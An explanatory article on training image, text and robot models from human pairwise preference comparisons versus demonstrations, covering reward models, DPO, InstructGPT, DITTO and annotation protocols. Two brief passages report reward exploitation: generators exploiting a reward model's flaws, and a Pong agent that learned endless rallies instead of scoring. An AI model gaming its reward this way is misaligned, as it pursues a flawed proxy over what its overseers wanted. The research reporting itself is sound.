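# Training generative models from pairwise human preference comparisons

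## What comparisons and demonstrations are, and how a model learns from each

Training on pairwise preference comparisons is a method for improving generative models, the programs that produce pictures, text, sound and other media on request. People choose the better of two outputs that a model made for the same request, and developers use many such choices to adjust the model. In the older method, imitation, people make examples of the desired output and the model learns to produce things like them. Developers of current image models generally use imitation first, then comparisons.

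Comparisons take less skill to provide than demonstrations. Someone who cannot draw can usually tell which of two drawings is closer to what they wanted. A *non-expert rater* is a person who can judge an output but has no special skill in producing it.

### How a generative model produces an output

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images, text or audio, so that it can generate new examples resembling its training data. For pictures, the distribution gives high probability to arrangements of pixels that look like photographs or drawings and almost none to television static. Nobody can write such a distribution down directly. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, in *Visual Generation in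 the New Era*, a survey of image generation). The main families of model break the job into manageable pieces in different ways.

An *autoregressive model* produces an output one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and a code for a small patch in a picture. After "The cat sat on the", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, high for "mat" and low for "Tuesday". It draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. The image model LlamaGen builds pictures from patch codes in the same way. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the exact probability of the whole output, which is useful for several training methods described later.

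A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Developers train the network by adding a known amount of noise to a real picture and having it predict the noise they added. They repeat this at every noise level, from a faint speckle to pure static. When the trained network turns static into a picture of a lighthouse at dusk, the early steps mostly settle the layout, a dark tower against a paler sky, and the later steps fill in windows and waves. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. Early diffusion models needed hundreds or thousands of steps per picture.

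A *flow model* does the same job along straighter paths. During training, developers draw a straight line from a sample of noise x₀ to a real picture x₁, so that the point a fraction t of the way along is

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

and the network learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.1 in the noise and 0.9 in the picture. The target is then 0.8, and a quarter of the way along the pixel stands at 0.3. When the model generates something new there is no x₁ to aim at, so the computer follows the predicted direction in short steps until it arrives at a picture. Straighter paths need fewer steps, and Stable Diffusion 3 and many later image models work this way. With diffusion and flow models alike, computing the exact probability of one finished picture is expensive, as Lai and colleagues note, and this complicates training on comparisons.

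### Pretraining, then demonstrations

A model learns most of what it can do in *pretraining*, from a loosely filtered collection that typically contains billions of captioned pictures or a large part of the text on the web. A pretrained model imitates that collection, including its faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from text. Prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with fragments about governors, gambling law and plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

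The next stage uses *demonstrations*, which are human-made examples of the desired output that the model trains to imitate. A demonstration can be existing work, such as a professional photograph that a curator picks from an archive. *Supervised fine-tuning* further trains an existing model to imitate chosen examples. It works essentially like pretraining but uses a smaller and better collection. In the image pipelines that Wu and colleagues describe, the first phase uses more than 100 million filtered pictures, and the last uses between 100,000 and one million expert-curated ones. This small final set has an outsized effect on what users notice.

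The same survey uses the prompt "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" to illustrate a common fault, in which models produce an attractive picture with the objects in the wrong places. To teach by demonstration, developers have an illustrator draw the scene correctly, then add the picture and its prompt to the fine-tuning set. A diffusion model is then trained to remove noise from the picture, while an autoregressive model is trained to predict its patches in order. Both methods make that picture and similar ones more probable for that prompt. The model also learns the illustrator's camera angle, grey background and slightly clumsy shadows, because nothing in the picture marks the cube's position as the part that mattered.

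Wu and colleagues report that when a model learns by imitation, intensive fine-tuning reaches a point where more examples hardly improve the quality of its images or how closely they follow the prompt. They also report that the images become more alike, sharper but more conventional. They attribute this to a training objective that lets the model leave out whole kinds of picture. This explanation seems doubtful in general, because the usual likelihood objective heavily penalizes a model for giving no probability to something in its training data, as Lai and colleagues show. A more likely cause is that the curated collection is narrow.

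### What one comparison carries

A *pairwise comparison* is a person's judgment of which of two outputs is better. Suppose the model itself answers the prompt twice. Picture A has the cube on the left, under flat lighting. Picture B is prettier, but the cube is on the right. A rater who sees both chooses A, so A is the preferred output and B the rejected one. Some projects also let the rater declare a tie. The record consists of the prompt, the two pictures and the choice, which is the only part that comes from the rater.

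A single choice between two outputs carries very little information. In a robotics paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) put the maximum at one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If nine raters in ten would choose A, the answer carries only about 0.47 bits on average. Allowing a tie raises the maximum to about 1.58 bits. Many image products show several pictures and let the user pick one, which Lambert calls the default for image models in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. A pick from four carries at most two bits, and developers can turn it into three pairs in which the chosen picture beats each of the others.

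A demonstration carries more because the person selects from a far larger set. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of teaching as choices and ask what the person was choosing from. Write r(x) for how good the person thinks picture x is. Choosing A over B gives one inequality:

r(A) ≥ r(B)

A demonstration D gives one for every picture that the person could have made instead:

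r(D) ≥ r(x) for all x

In practice, researchers soften these inequalities to allow for mistakes. A person who picks one picture out of a million equally plausible ones supplies about 20 bits of information, and an illustrator chooses from a much wider range.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot crossing a room with a rug. A person compares two routes that both reach the goal and chooses the one that avoids the rug. This rules out every hypothesis in which walking on the rug is good, but leaves open whether the person cares about reaching the goal, because both routes reach it. A demonstrated route settles both points, because the person could have stopped short of the goal. Similarly, the choice of A over B is no evidence that the rater wants a cube, because both pictures had one. But nobody observes the larger set of alternatives to a demonstration, so developers have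 to guess which ones the person had in mind or could have produced.

Even large collections of comparisons are small in this sense. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on training image models with little human feedback, reports that ImageReward, an early reward model for images, was trained on 137,000 comparisons. At one bit each, the answers would fit in about 17 kilobytes, while a single uncompressed image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786 kilobytes. These figures overstate the gap, since most of the detail in an image is incidental to what people wanted, but they explain why nobody trains an image generator from scratch on comparisons.

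Comparisons are useful once the model can produce both good and bad answers and only needs to be shifted towards the good ones. Palan (2019) argues in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that, for robots, learning a complicated scoring function from comparisons alone is very inefficient, and that a few demonstrations can narrow the search first. Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations before comparisons is the most efficient order in a simple setting where the person's wishes are a weighted sum of known features. The proof does not transfer to image generators, but their developers have arrived at the same order.

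A comparison also contains a rejected output, which a demonstration lacks. Picture B is a mistake this model really makes, and the rater has marked it as worse. Fine-tuning on the illustrator's picture affects B only indirectly. Lambert adds that fine-tuning adjusts a language model token by token towards one specific response, whereas a preference applies to the whole response and indicates what a better one looks like. This matters a good deal for the cube and the sphere, because no single patch of picture B is wrong.

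### Two routes from comparisons to a better generator

Developers can use the comparisons to train a separate judge, or they can train the generator on the compared outputs directly.

The judge is a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices, so A should score higher than B. Learning whether A won for its layout or for its flat lighting takes many pairs in which the two vary separately. The generator then produces new pictures for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more probable. A *KL penalty*, which grows as the generator's outputs drift away from those of a frozen earlier copy (the *reference model*), limits that drift. The reward model can score any number of new pictures without another human answer. But the score only approximates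 human judgment, and Lai and colleagues warn that training can exploit its flaws. They also note that the method takes a lot of computation, because the generator has to keep producing new samples and several large networks must run at once.

The direct route uses no separate judge. The best-known method is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. It uses the pair A and B to train the generator, raising the probability of A relative to B compared with the reference model. Lai and colleagues show that this has the same goal as the first route, with the change in the generator's own probabilities as the score. Training becomes simpler and steadier. In its basic form, however, DPO learns only from pictures already in the collection, so if the generator develops a new fault later, no pair will contain it. For diffusion models, the probabilities also take a lot of computation, so developers have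 to use an approximation.

Current image models learn from both demonstrations and comparisons. Wu and colleagues read ten technical reports on leading image models from April 2025 to April 2026 and found that all ten systems went through pretraining, an intermediate stage on better data, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The survey uses "reinforcement learning" for the whole preference stage, where the systems commonly combined DPO with GRPO, a method that generates a group of pictures for one prompt and rewards each by how far its score is above the group's average. The scores can also come from automatic judges that weren't trained on human ratings, so not all of this feedback is human.

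### How the method developed

The statistics of paired comparison are much older than generative models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, a way to place things on a scale, such as perceived weight or strength of opinion, when people can only compare them two at a time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published another model of paired comparisons in 1952, and most reward models still use it.

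Machine learning took up the idea through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to 2011, when two groups independently proposed replacing the numerical reward with choices between behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the approach to deep neural networks, using video games and simulated robots. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it widely known. Those systems have since been superseded, but current ones still use their three-stage recipe of fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning.

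Researchers introduced DPO for text models in May 2023. That year, several groups also applied human feedback to image generators. ImageReward was among the first, and a version of DPO for diffusion models came soon after. Video followed in 2024 with InstructVideo. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) listed 3D generation among the fields with their own preference methods. Researchers have since also trained music and speech models on comparisons.

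## Deciding whether comparisons can replace demonstrations

Comparisons can replace demonstrations when people can recognize a good output more easily than they can make one, the starting model already produces acceptable outputs some of the time, and raters can see the differences that matter. Researchers have taught simulated robots new movements from comparisons alone. The best-known early text models used comparisons in addition to demonstrations. For teaching a model one person's writing style, a handful of demonstrations worked better than hundreds of comparisons.

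### When comparisons are enough

The gap between how well people can recognize a good result and how well they can produce one depends on the task. It is wide for drawing, and wider for controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. It is small for an email in one's own style, which a person can write in a few minutes, and they will notice that every draft the model produces sounds like somebody else. Even people who can perform a task well may want a machine to do it differently. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

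The starting model matters because raters can only choose among the outputs it produces. Suppose a fraction p of its outputs are acceptable. Two independent outputs for the same prompt then include exactly one acceptable output with probability

2p(1 − p)

If 30% of a model's outputs are acceptable, about 42 in 100 random pairs will contain one acceptable and one unacceptable output. If 1% are acceptable, only about 2 in 100 pairs will. If one in ten thousand is acceptable, a rater would have to view about 5,000 pairs on average to find one such pair.

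This count is somewhat pessimistic, because a choice between two bad outputs can still show which is closer to the desired behavior. For example, a robot learning to walk may stay up a little longer in one clip than in another. Raters can see the difference, and training on their choices produces a slightly better walker for the next clips. Comparisons can build a skill from nothing this way if raters can see each step of progress and keep judging new outputs. They fail if none of the outputs comes closer to the desired behavior.

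Raters also have to be able to perceive the difference between the two options. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour and asks whether 24.9 or 25.1 would be better. In theory the question is ideal because the answer would halve the range, but no passenger could answer it. When they tested two automatic methods of choosing questions with real participants, the method that ignored the limits of human perception produced more pairs that people could not tell apart. Raters can also miss large differences when they see or hear only part of an output. A 3D chair that looks perfect from the front may have no back, and a two-second excerpt from a song cannot reveal whether the chorus returns.

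### Robots and games learned from comparisons alone

Christiano and colleagues set out to teach control programs tasks that people can recognize but not necessarily perform. The programs started with random behaviour and had no demonstrations to imitate. Raters watched pairs of clips, each clip 1 to 2 seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to judge. The researchers discarded the pairs that raters couldn't judge. The reward model and the control programs both trained during the rating, so raters kept seeing recent behaviour.

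The team first used eight tasks in a physics simulator and seven Atari games, all of which already had a numerical reward. They hid the reward from the learner, blacked out the score on the game screens, and used the reward to measure progress. In some runs they also used it to answer the comparisons automatically, which gave them a perfectly consistent rater to compare with the human ones.

On the simulated robots, programs trained with 700 human answers did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as automatic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On a four-legged robot called Ant, however, human answers worked better than automatic ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

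The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers, the programs improved substantially on most games, but often only as much as they did with 40% fewer automatic answers. On Qbert, a game of hopping between blocks, the program never learned to beat the first level from human answers, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. On the racing game Enduro, the program trained on human answers did better than the one trained on the true score. A program seldom discovers overtaking by chance, and raters gave it credit for any progress towards passing another car. The human results come from one run per task, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

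Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm supplied most of these answers. For two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers did the rating instead to save time. The contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per pair, and each experiment took them between half an hour and five hours.

These non-expert raters applied a standard set in advance rather than their own taste. For the hopping robot, they had written instructions to favor movement to the right and use height only as a tie-breaker. They had to play an Atari game for five minutes before rating it. Such a standard is considerably easier to set for a hopping robot than for a love song.

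The experiments with new behaviours are closer to what a developer of generative models would want, since no reward existed for those behaviours. The one-legged Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800, also in under an hour. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught a program to keep level with other cars for much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made all these comparisons. The backflip shows that comparisons alone can teach a movement nobody had programmed or performed. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could have taught it, though they probably could have, since judging a backflip takes no knowledge of machine learning.

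Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with about 5,000 answers cost roughly $36 in labour (five hours at the US minimum wage) and about $25 in computing. Because the two costs were already similar, they argued that reducing the number of answers further would save little. That argument depends on each answer taking only a few seconds, and judging a long video or a page of text takes much longer.

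They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, using automatic answers throughout.

- *Fresh comparisons.* When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, results were poor. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and the control program pursued that part to odd extremes. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced endless rallies.
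- *Clip length.* On the robot tasks, single frames were much less useful than clips, and matching the results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips taught more per answer but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. The team settled on the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the clip.
- *Scores or comparisons.* On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on each clip's exact total reward, probably because those totals varied so much in size. On Atari, where the team reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better.

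The last experiment used no human scorers, so it cannot show whether people give better comparisons than scores. Christiano and colleagues report that, in their experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The result about fresh comparisons is the most relevant to generative models, because they too can start producing outputs unlike those in a fixed collection of pairs.

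### Early text models began with demonstrations

The two best-known early projects with language models both started from human-written text.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned the models on the posters' own summaries, drawn from a filtered set of 123,169. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on the labellers' choices and used reinforcement learning to train the summarization models to score higher with it. They released 64,832 comparisons.

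Labellers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) over the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for their summaries over the posters' by about five percentage points, but labellers still preferred those from a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

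The result is only limited evidence in favour of comparisons, because the two kinds of data were collected so differently. Reddit users wrote the demonstrations for free, with no particular reason to write well. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work by labellers whom the researchers instructed, monitored and corrected. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the expense kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations as a baseline. Their experiment shows that good comparisons can improve a model well beyond what mediocre demonstrations achieve, but not whether demonstrations by skilled writers, produced in the same number of hours, would have worked as well.

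Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to requests of all kinds and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so ranking collects comparisons quickly, although pairs from the same ranking contain much of the same information.

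The original GPT-3 did worst. A carefully written prompt with examples improved it, training on demonstrations improved it further, and training on comparisons gave the best results. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations about 73% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

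The 73% figure measures what comparisons add once a model has learned from demonstrations, so it is not a reason to leave the demonstrations out. Most of the outputs that the contractors ranked came from models already trained on demonstrations, and that training made the outputs plausible enough to be worth ranking.

In both projects the judges often disagreed. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other at the same rate, and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Random guessing between two options would produce 50% agreement. Training on comparisons can evidently work despite considerable disagreement, as long as there are many comparisons.

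### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Comparisons work worst when a person can easily make the desired output but the model produces nothing close to it. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested such a case in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. One of the researchers acted as the user, writing four examples for an email-writing task and judging 500 pairs of outputs from Mistral 7B, a small language model. DPO on the 500 comparisons never matched the researchers' own method, which used the four examples.

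They attribute this to the pairs, because Mistral's drafts were all so unlike the user's writing that choosing between two of them gave almost no information about the user's style. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on the four examples and drew the pairs from the improved model. That helped, but matching the four-example method would still have taken more than 500 comparisons. At half a minute each, 500 comparisons take over four hours, far longer than most people need to write four emails.

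The method, called DITTO, gets more out of each demonstration than plain imitation does:

1. It briefly fine-tunes the model on the user's examples.
2. The model writes several attempts of its own at the same prompts.
3. DITTO treats the user's example as the preferred output and each attempt as a rejected one, and trains the model on these pairs with DPO.
4. The improved model writes new attempts, and the process repeats. Some pairs also set the user's example against attempts from earlier rounds, or a later attempt against an earlier one.

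DITTO replaces human comparisons but keeps the training method used with them. It pairs each of the user's examples with the model's attempts at the same task, so four examples with ten attempts at each make 40 pairs per round without anyone judging them. This assumes that the user's version is always better, which is reasonable for personal style but riskier for tasks the user does badly. Some developers of image models similarly use real pictures as the preferred examples.

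The test of four demonstrations against 500 comparisons involved one person, who had helped to invent the winning method, and the researchers judged it on 20 pairs of outputs. Shaikh and colleagues call it a preliminary approximation. They have better evidence that a few demonstrations can be effective from a study of 16 participants, many of them doctoral students. Each participant supplied four emails and later chose between new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their comparisons, against 55.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same four emails and 46.9% for GPT-4 with a prompt that the participant had written and refined.

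The participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. Correcting a draft takes less skill than writing one, so for text, correction is a useful middle option between demonstrations and comparisons. It helps less with pictures and music, because fixing a badly drawn hand or a clumsy bass line takes much of the skill that the rater lacks.

### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

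People sometimes give both poor demonstrations and poor comparisons because the task is hard or they are in a hurry. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied how best to use comparisons in that situation. In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable human. It wrote flawed answers to mathematics, database and general questions, which were used to train a larger model, and then it judged pairs of the larger model's answers.

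After fine-tuning on the flawed answers, the larger model was more accurate than its teacher. Further training with DPO on the unreliable comparisons helped little or not at all, and sometimes did harm. DPO did help when Ye and colleagues instead used a judge that was always correct.

They trace the failure to DPO's limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. A loose limit lets the model learn the judge's mistakes, while a tight one keeps it too close to the starting model to lose the errors absorbed from the demonstrations.

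Iterative label refinement instead uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tunes one model on each. Each model then answers the prompts in the half it has not seen, which prevents it from repeating the errors it was trained on. The judge compares each original demonstration with the new answer, and the preferred version goes into the collection, with at most 15% of the examples replaced per round. A new model is then trained from the pretrained one on the revised collection. The previous models affect it only through these examples, so it can change a great deal without being optimized for a flawed score. Refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings. The comparisons were necessary, because replacing demonstrations with unchecked model answers made the results worse.

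Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people. Workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations, spending one to two minutes on each. They also made 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. Refinement again improved the model more, while DPO levelled off or improved slowly. One worker had explained "random forest", a statistical method, as an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker compared this with the model's correct explanation and chose the model's. Recognizing the right answer was easier than producing it, and the comparison permanently removed the bad example.

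A comparison in this study took about half as long as a demonstration, a much smaller time saving than with the robot clips. The instructions were also fairly easy, and the results suggested that people compared answers quite reliably even in a hurry. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, and training with a separate reward model might have worked better. Their work is therefore better evidence about where to use comparisons than about whether demonstrations are superior. For an image model, the equivalent would be to let raters replace weak pictures in the fine-tuning set with better generated ones. SAM 3D, which turns photographs into 3D objects, was trained partly on shapes that raters had picked from several candidates, and artists built the shapes that the models could not.

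### One demonstration, then comparisons

Combining demonstrations with comparisons can work better than using demonstrations alone, as Bıyık and colleagues found with a robot arm. Their 15 participants had to teach it to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person trained the arm once with five keyboard-controlled demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that a simulated user would teach about equally well either way.

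Real users judged that the arm trained with comparisons did the task better, and more of them would choose that system again. Many had struggled with the keyboard, so their five demonstrations were poor. The arm that learned only from those demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the researchers moved the block closer in a test, that arm sometimes did not reach for the goal.

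Participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use, partly because the computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each question. The study shows the value of adding comparisons, but it had no group that used comparisons alone, so it did not test with people how much the single demonstration helps.

Simulations partly fill that gap. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, a program learned as much about its simulated user's preferences as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in an arm task. One demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. Two further demonstrations helped in the first two tasks but slowed learning in the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give. The number of comparisons replaced would be different for an image generator, because these programs only had to weigh a few known features,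 such as speed or distance from an obstacle.

### A checklist for a new project

A small trial can mostly settle whether comparisons can replace demonstrations. Developers can generate outputs for typical prompts (as a rule of thumb, ten outputs for each of about 50 prompts), count the prompts with at least one acceptable output, and ask several intended raters to judge the same pairs independently.

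- If most prompts have an acceptable output, raters agree about as often as those in the text projects did (73% to 77%), and good examples would need scarce skill, use comparisons alone. Budget for new pairs as the model changes.
- If acceptable outputs are rare, begin with demonstrations, even a few, and collect comparisons from the improved model.
- If the user can make or correct an example in minutes and wants a personal style, use demonstrations. Pairing them with the model's own attempts may get more out of them.
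- If the existing demonstrations are uneven and the raters are unreliable, use comparisons to replace the weakest demonstrations before training on preferences.
- If raters agree little more often than chance, change what they see before paying for more answers. They may need a longer clip, another view of the object or a clearer definition of "better". If that fails, the task needs expert raters.

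## Collecting the comparisons

To collect comparisons, a team needs prompts, outputs to pair, a question for the raters, and the raters. Training cannot make up for a poor choice at this stage. For example, if no rater sees a logo, the model will learn very little about logos from the comparisons.

### Choosing the prompts

Prompts should resemble what users will ask for. Captions of ordinary photographs are easy to obtain, but people often want pictures that no camera could take. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) therefore built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between the resulting images.

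Prompts from real users have their own faults. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts written for Stable Diffusion. About 15% contained the name of one illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contained "artstation", the name of an art website. Such words only help with models trained on them. Some prompts also ask for contradictory styles, such as a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism, which leaves raters unsure what to look for. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence, which makes the prompts easier to judge but less like what people type.

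A few popular prompts can make up a large share of a collection. In Pick-a-Pic, prompts that occur more than 50 times are 4.7% of the distinct prompts but account for 34.9% of the examples, according to Wu, Hao and colleagues. During training, Kirstain and colleagues give an example less weight the more often its prompt occurs. A team that selects its own prompts can avoid the problem. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how similar the DiffusionDB prompts were to one another and picked 10,000 that covered the range. Their annotators also marked prompts that were too vague to judge, such as "low quality".

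### Choosing which outputs to pair

The two outputs can come from one model or from different models. A *seed* determines the random noise that a diffusion or flow model starts from, so one model with several seeds produces several pictures for the same prompt. These pairs show the model's current mistakes, but the pictures are often close in quality, which makes raters disagree more.

Wu, Hao and colleagues measured how often raters agreed when comparing pictures from nine generators. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 62.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. Pairs from different generators are useful for a reward model that has to score pictures from many generators. However, the reward model may learn to recognize the look of a good generator without learning what makes one of that generator's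 pictures better than another.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) widened the range further in *HPSv3* by adding 57,759 high-quality photographs to the output of 16 generators. They did this because earlier datasets contained no pictures good enough to mark the upper end of the scale.

After each choice, the Pick-a-Pic app replaces the losing picture and keeps the winner, so later pairs usually include a picture that has already won a comparison. SAM 3D's raters compared 3D shapes in a similar sequence.

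For improving one generator, pairs from that generator are the better default. Pairs from several models make more sense for a general-purpose judge.

### The form of the answer

The simplest method is to show a rater two outputs and ask which is better. Kirstain and colleagues tried three versions in their app: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. Two images with ties produced the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. Allowing ties also keeps forced guesses from being recorded as preferences.

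Larger groups produce more pairs per answer. With n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Picking the best settles n − 1 of them, and picking the best and the worst settles

2n − 3

Picking the best of six pictures gives 5 pairwise comparisons, picking the best and the worst gives 9, and ranking all six gives 15. A full ranking takes longer, and the middle places are the hardest to decide. Xu and colleagues made ranking easier by having annotators drag four to nine images into five slots, ordered from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

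The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* by Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a protocol based on best and worst:

1. The model generates several images for one prompt, using different seeds.
2. If the prompt has no reference image, an annotator picks the best and the worst, or flags all of them as poor.
3. If there is a reference image, the annotator first compares the outputs with it. When they differ from it significantly, the annotator marks the worst output as rejected, and the reference image can serve as the preferred one.
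4. The team trains the generator on the resulting pairs with DPO.

The option to flag every picture as poor lets the team set aside groups in which even the best of five has a flaw such as mangled hands. The reference images reintroduce demonstrations for prompts where the model's own attempts fall well short.

Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a protocol that derives pairs from scores rather than direct comparisons. Meituan balanced its prompts across categories, generated six images for each prompt with different seeds, and had annotators score every image from 1 to 5. It then discarded the 3s and paired images that scored 4 or 5 with images that scored 1 or 2. A prompt whose images score 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 yields six pairs, because each of the two high-scoring images can be paired with each of the three low-scoring ones. A prompt yields no pairs if all its images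 score 3 or higher.

Every LongCat pair therefore has a gap of at least two points, so few labels should be reversed. However, the model never learns what separates a 5 from a 4, and prompts on which it always succeeds or always fails yield no pairs. That is reasonable for Meituan's goal of removing common structural faults, but a team trying to refine an already good model would lose most of its useful pairs. Qwen's protocol can still produce a pair when all the images are decent.

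Annotators may also use the scale differently, so one person's 4 can be another's 3. Having the same annotator score all six images for a prompt largely avoids this problem.

### One overall question or several

Raters asked which image is better overall must decide for themselves how to weigh beauty against accuracy, unless the instructions tell them. Wu, Hao and colleagues told their annotators to choose the more attractive and better-made image even if the other one matched the prompt more closely, and to use prompt match only when the images were about equally appealing. Under that rule, a prettier picture with a red cube on the wrong side of a blue sphere would beat a plainer one with the cube on the correct side. Training on these choices to improve prompt match would therefore conflict with the instructions the annotators were given.

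Asking annotators about each quality separately distinguishes the reasons for their preferences. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate each image from 1 to 7 for prompt match, for fidelity (whether it looks realistic and free of errors) and overall. The annotators also ticked boxes for specific problems, then ranked the images. They marked 21% of images as having faulty bodies, which an overall ranking could not have revealed. The ranking still needed rules for when criteria conflicted. For instance, annotators were told to rank a less toxic image above one that followed the prompt more closely.

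In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three annotators scored each image separately on a five-point scale for plausibility and prompt match, among other things. All three gave the same score on about 25% of the samples, and their scores were within one point of each other on about 85%. A one-point difference is enough to reverse a comparison between two similar images, so the 85% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

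Asking a separate question about each goal is most useful when the goals often conflict. An image-editing model has to follow the instruction and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, and a rater may dislike a result because it fails at either. For this reason, *EditReward* (2025) collected about 200,000 human judgments of edited images on several dimensions. For a first project, the best compromise is probably one overall question plus a few checkboxes for common faults, which shows why outputs lose without making every judgment several times longer.

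### Who should judge

*Product users* know what they wanted. Kirstain and colleagues asked outsiders, who saw the prompt but not the idea behind it, to predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users. The outsiders scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (a prediction earned half a point if only the outsider or only the user declared a tie). Users are also unpaid. But they are a self-selected group, recruited through social media for Pick-a-Pic, and some click carelessly. The Pick-a-Pic app required a Google or Discord login, capped the number of judgments per person, and banned people who answered implausibly fast. MusicRL, a music model, also learned from users who received no instructions.

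Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless users of a text chatbot without checking their answers. The chatbot draws its two responses from different models, A and B, of which A is known to be better. Let μ be the share of comparisons that A wins among attentive people, and η a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The user then chooses A with probability

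1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks A 70% of the time and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. Over 200 choices, the attentive user picks A about 140 times and the random clicker about 100, so they are easy to tell apart. With only 20 choices, the counts are about 14 and 10, and the difference could easily be chance. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, then how attentive each user is likely to be. The developers train only on the attentive users' choices.

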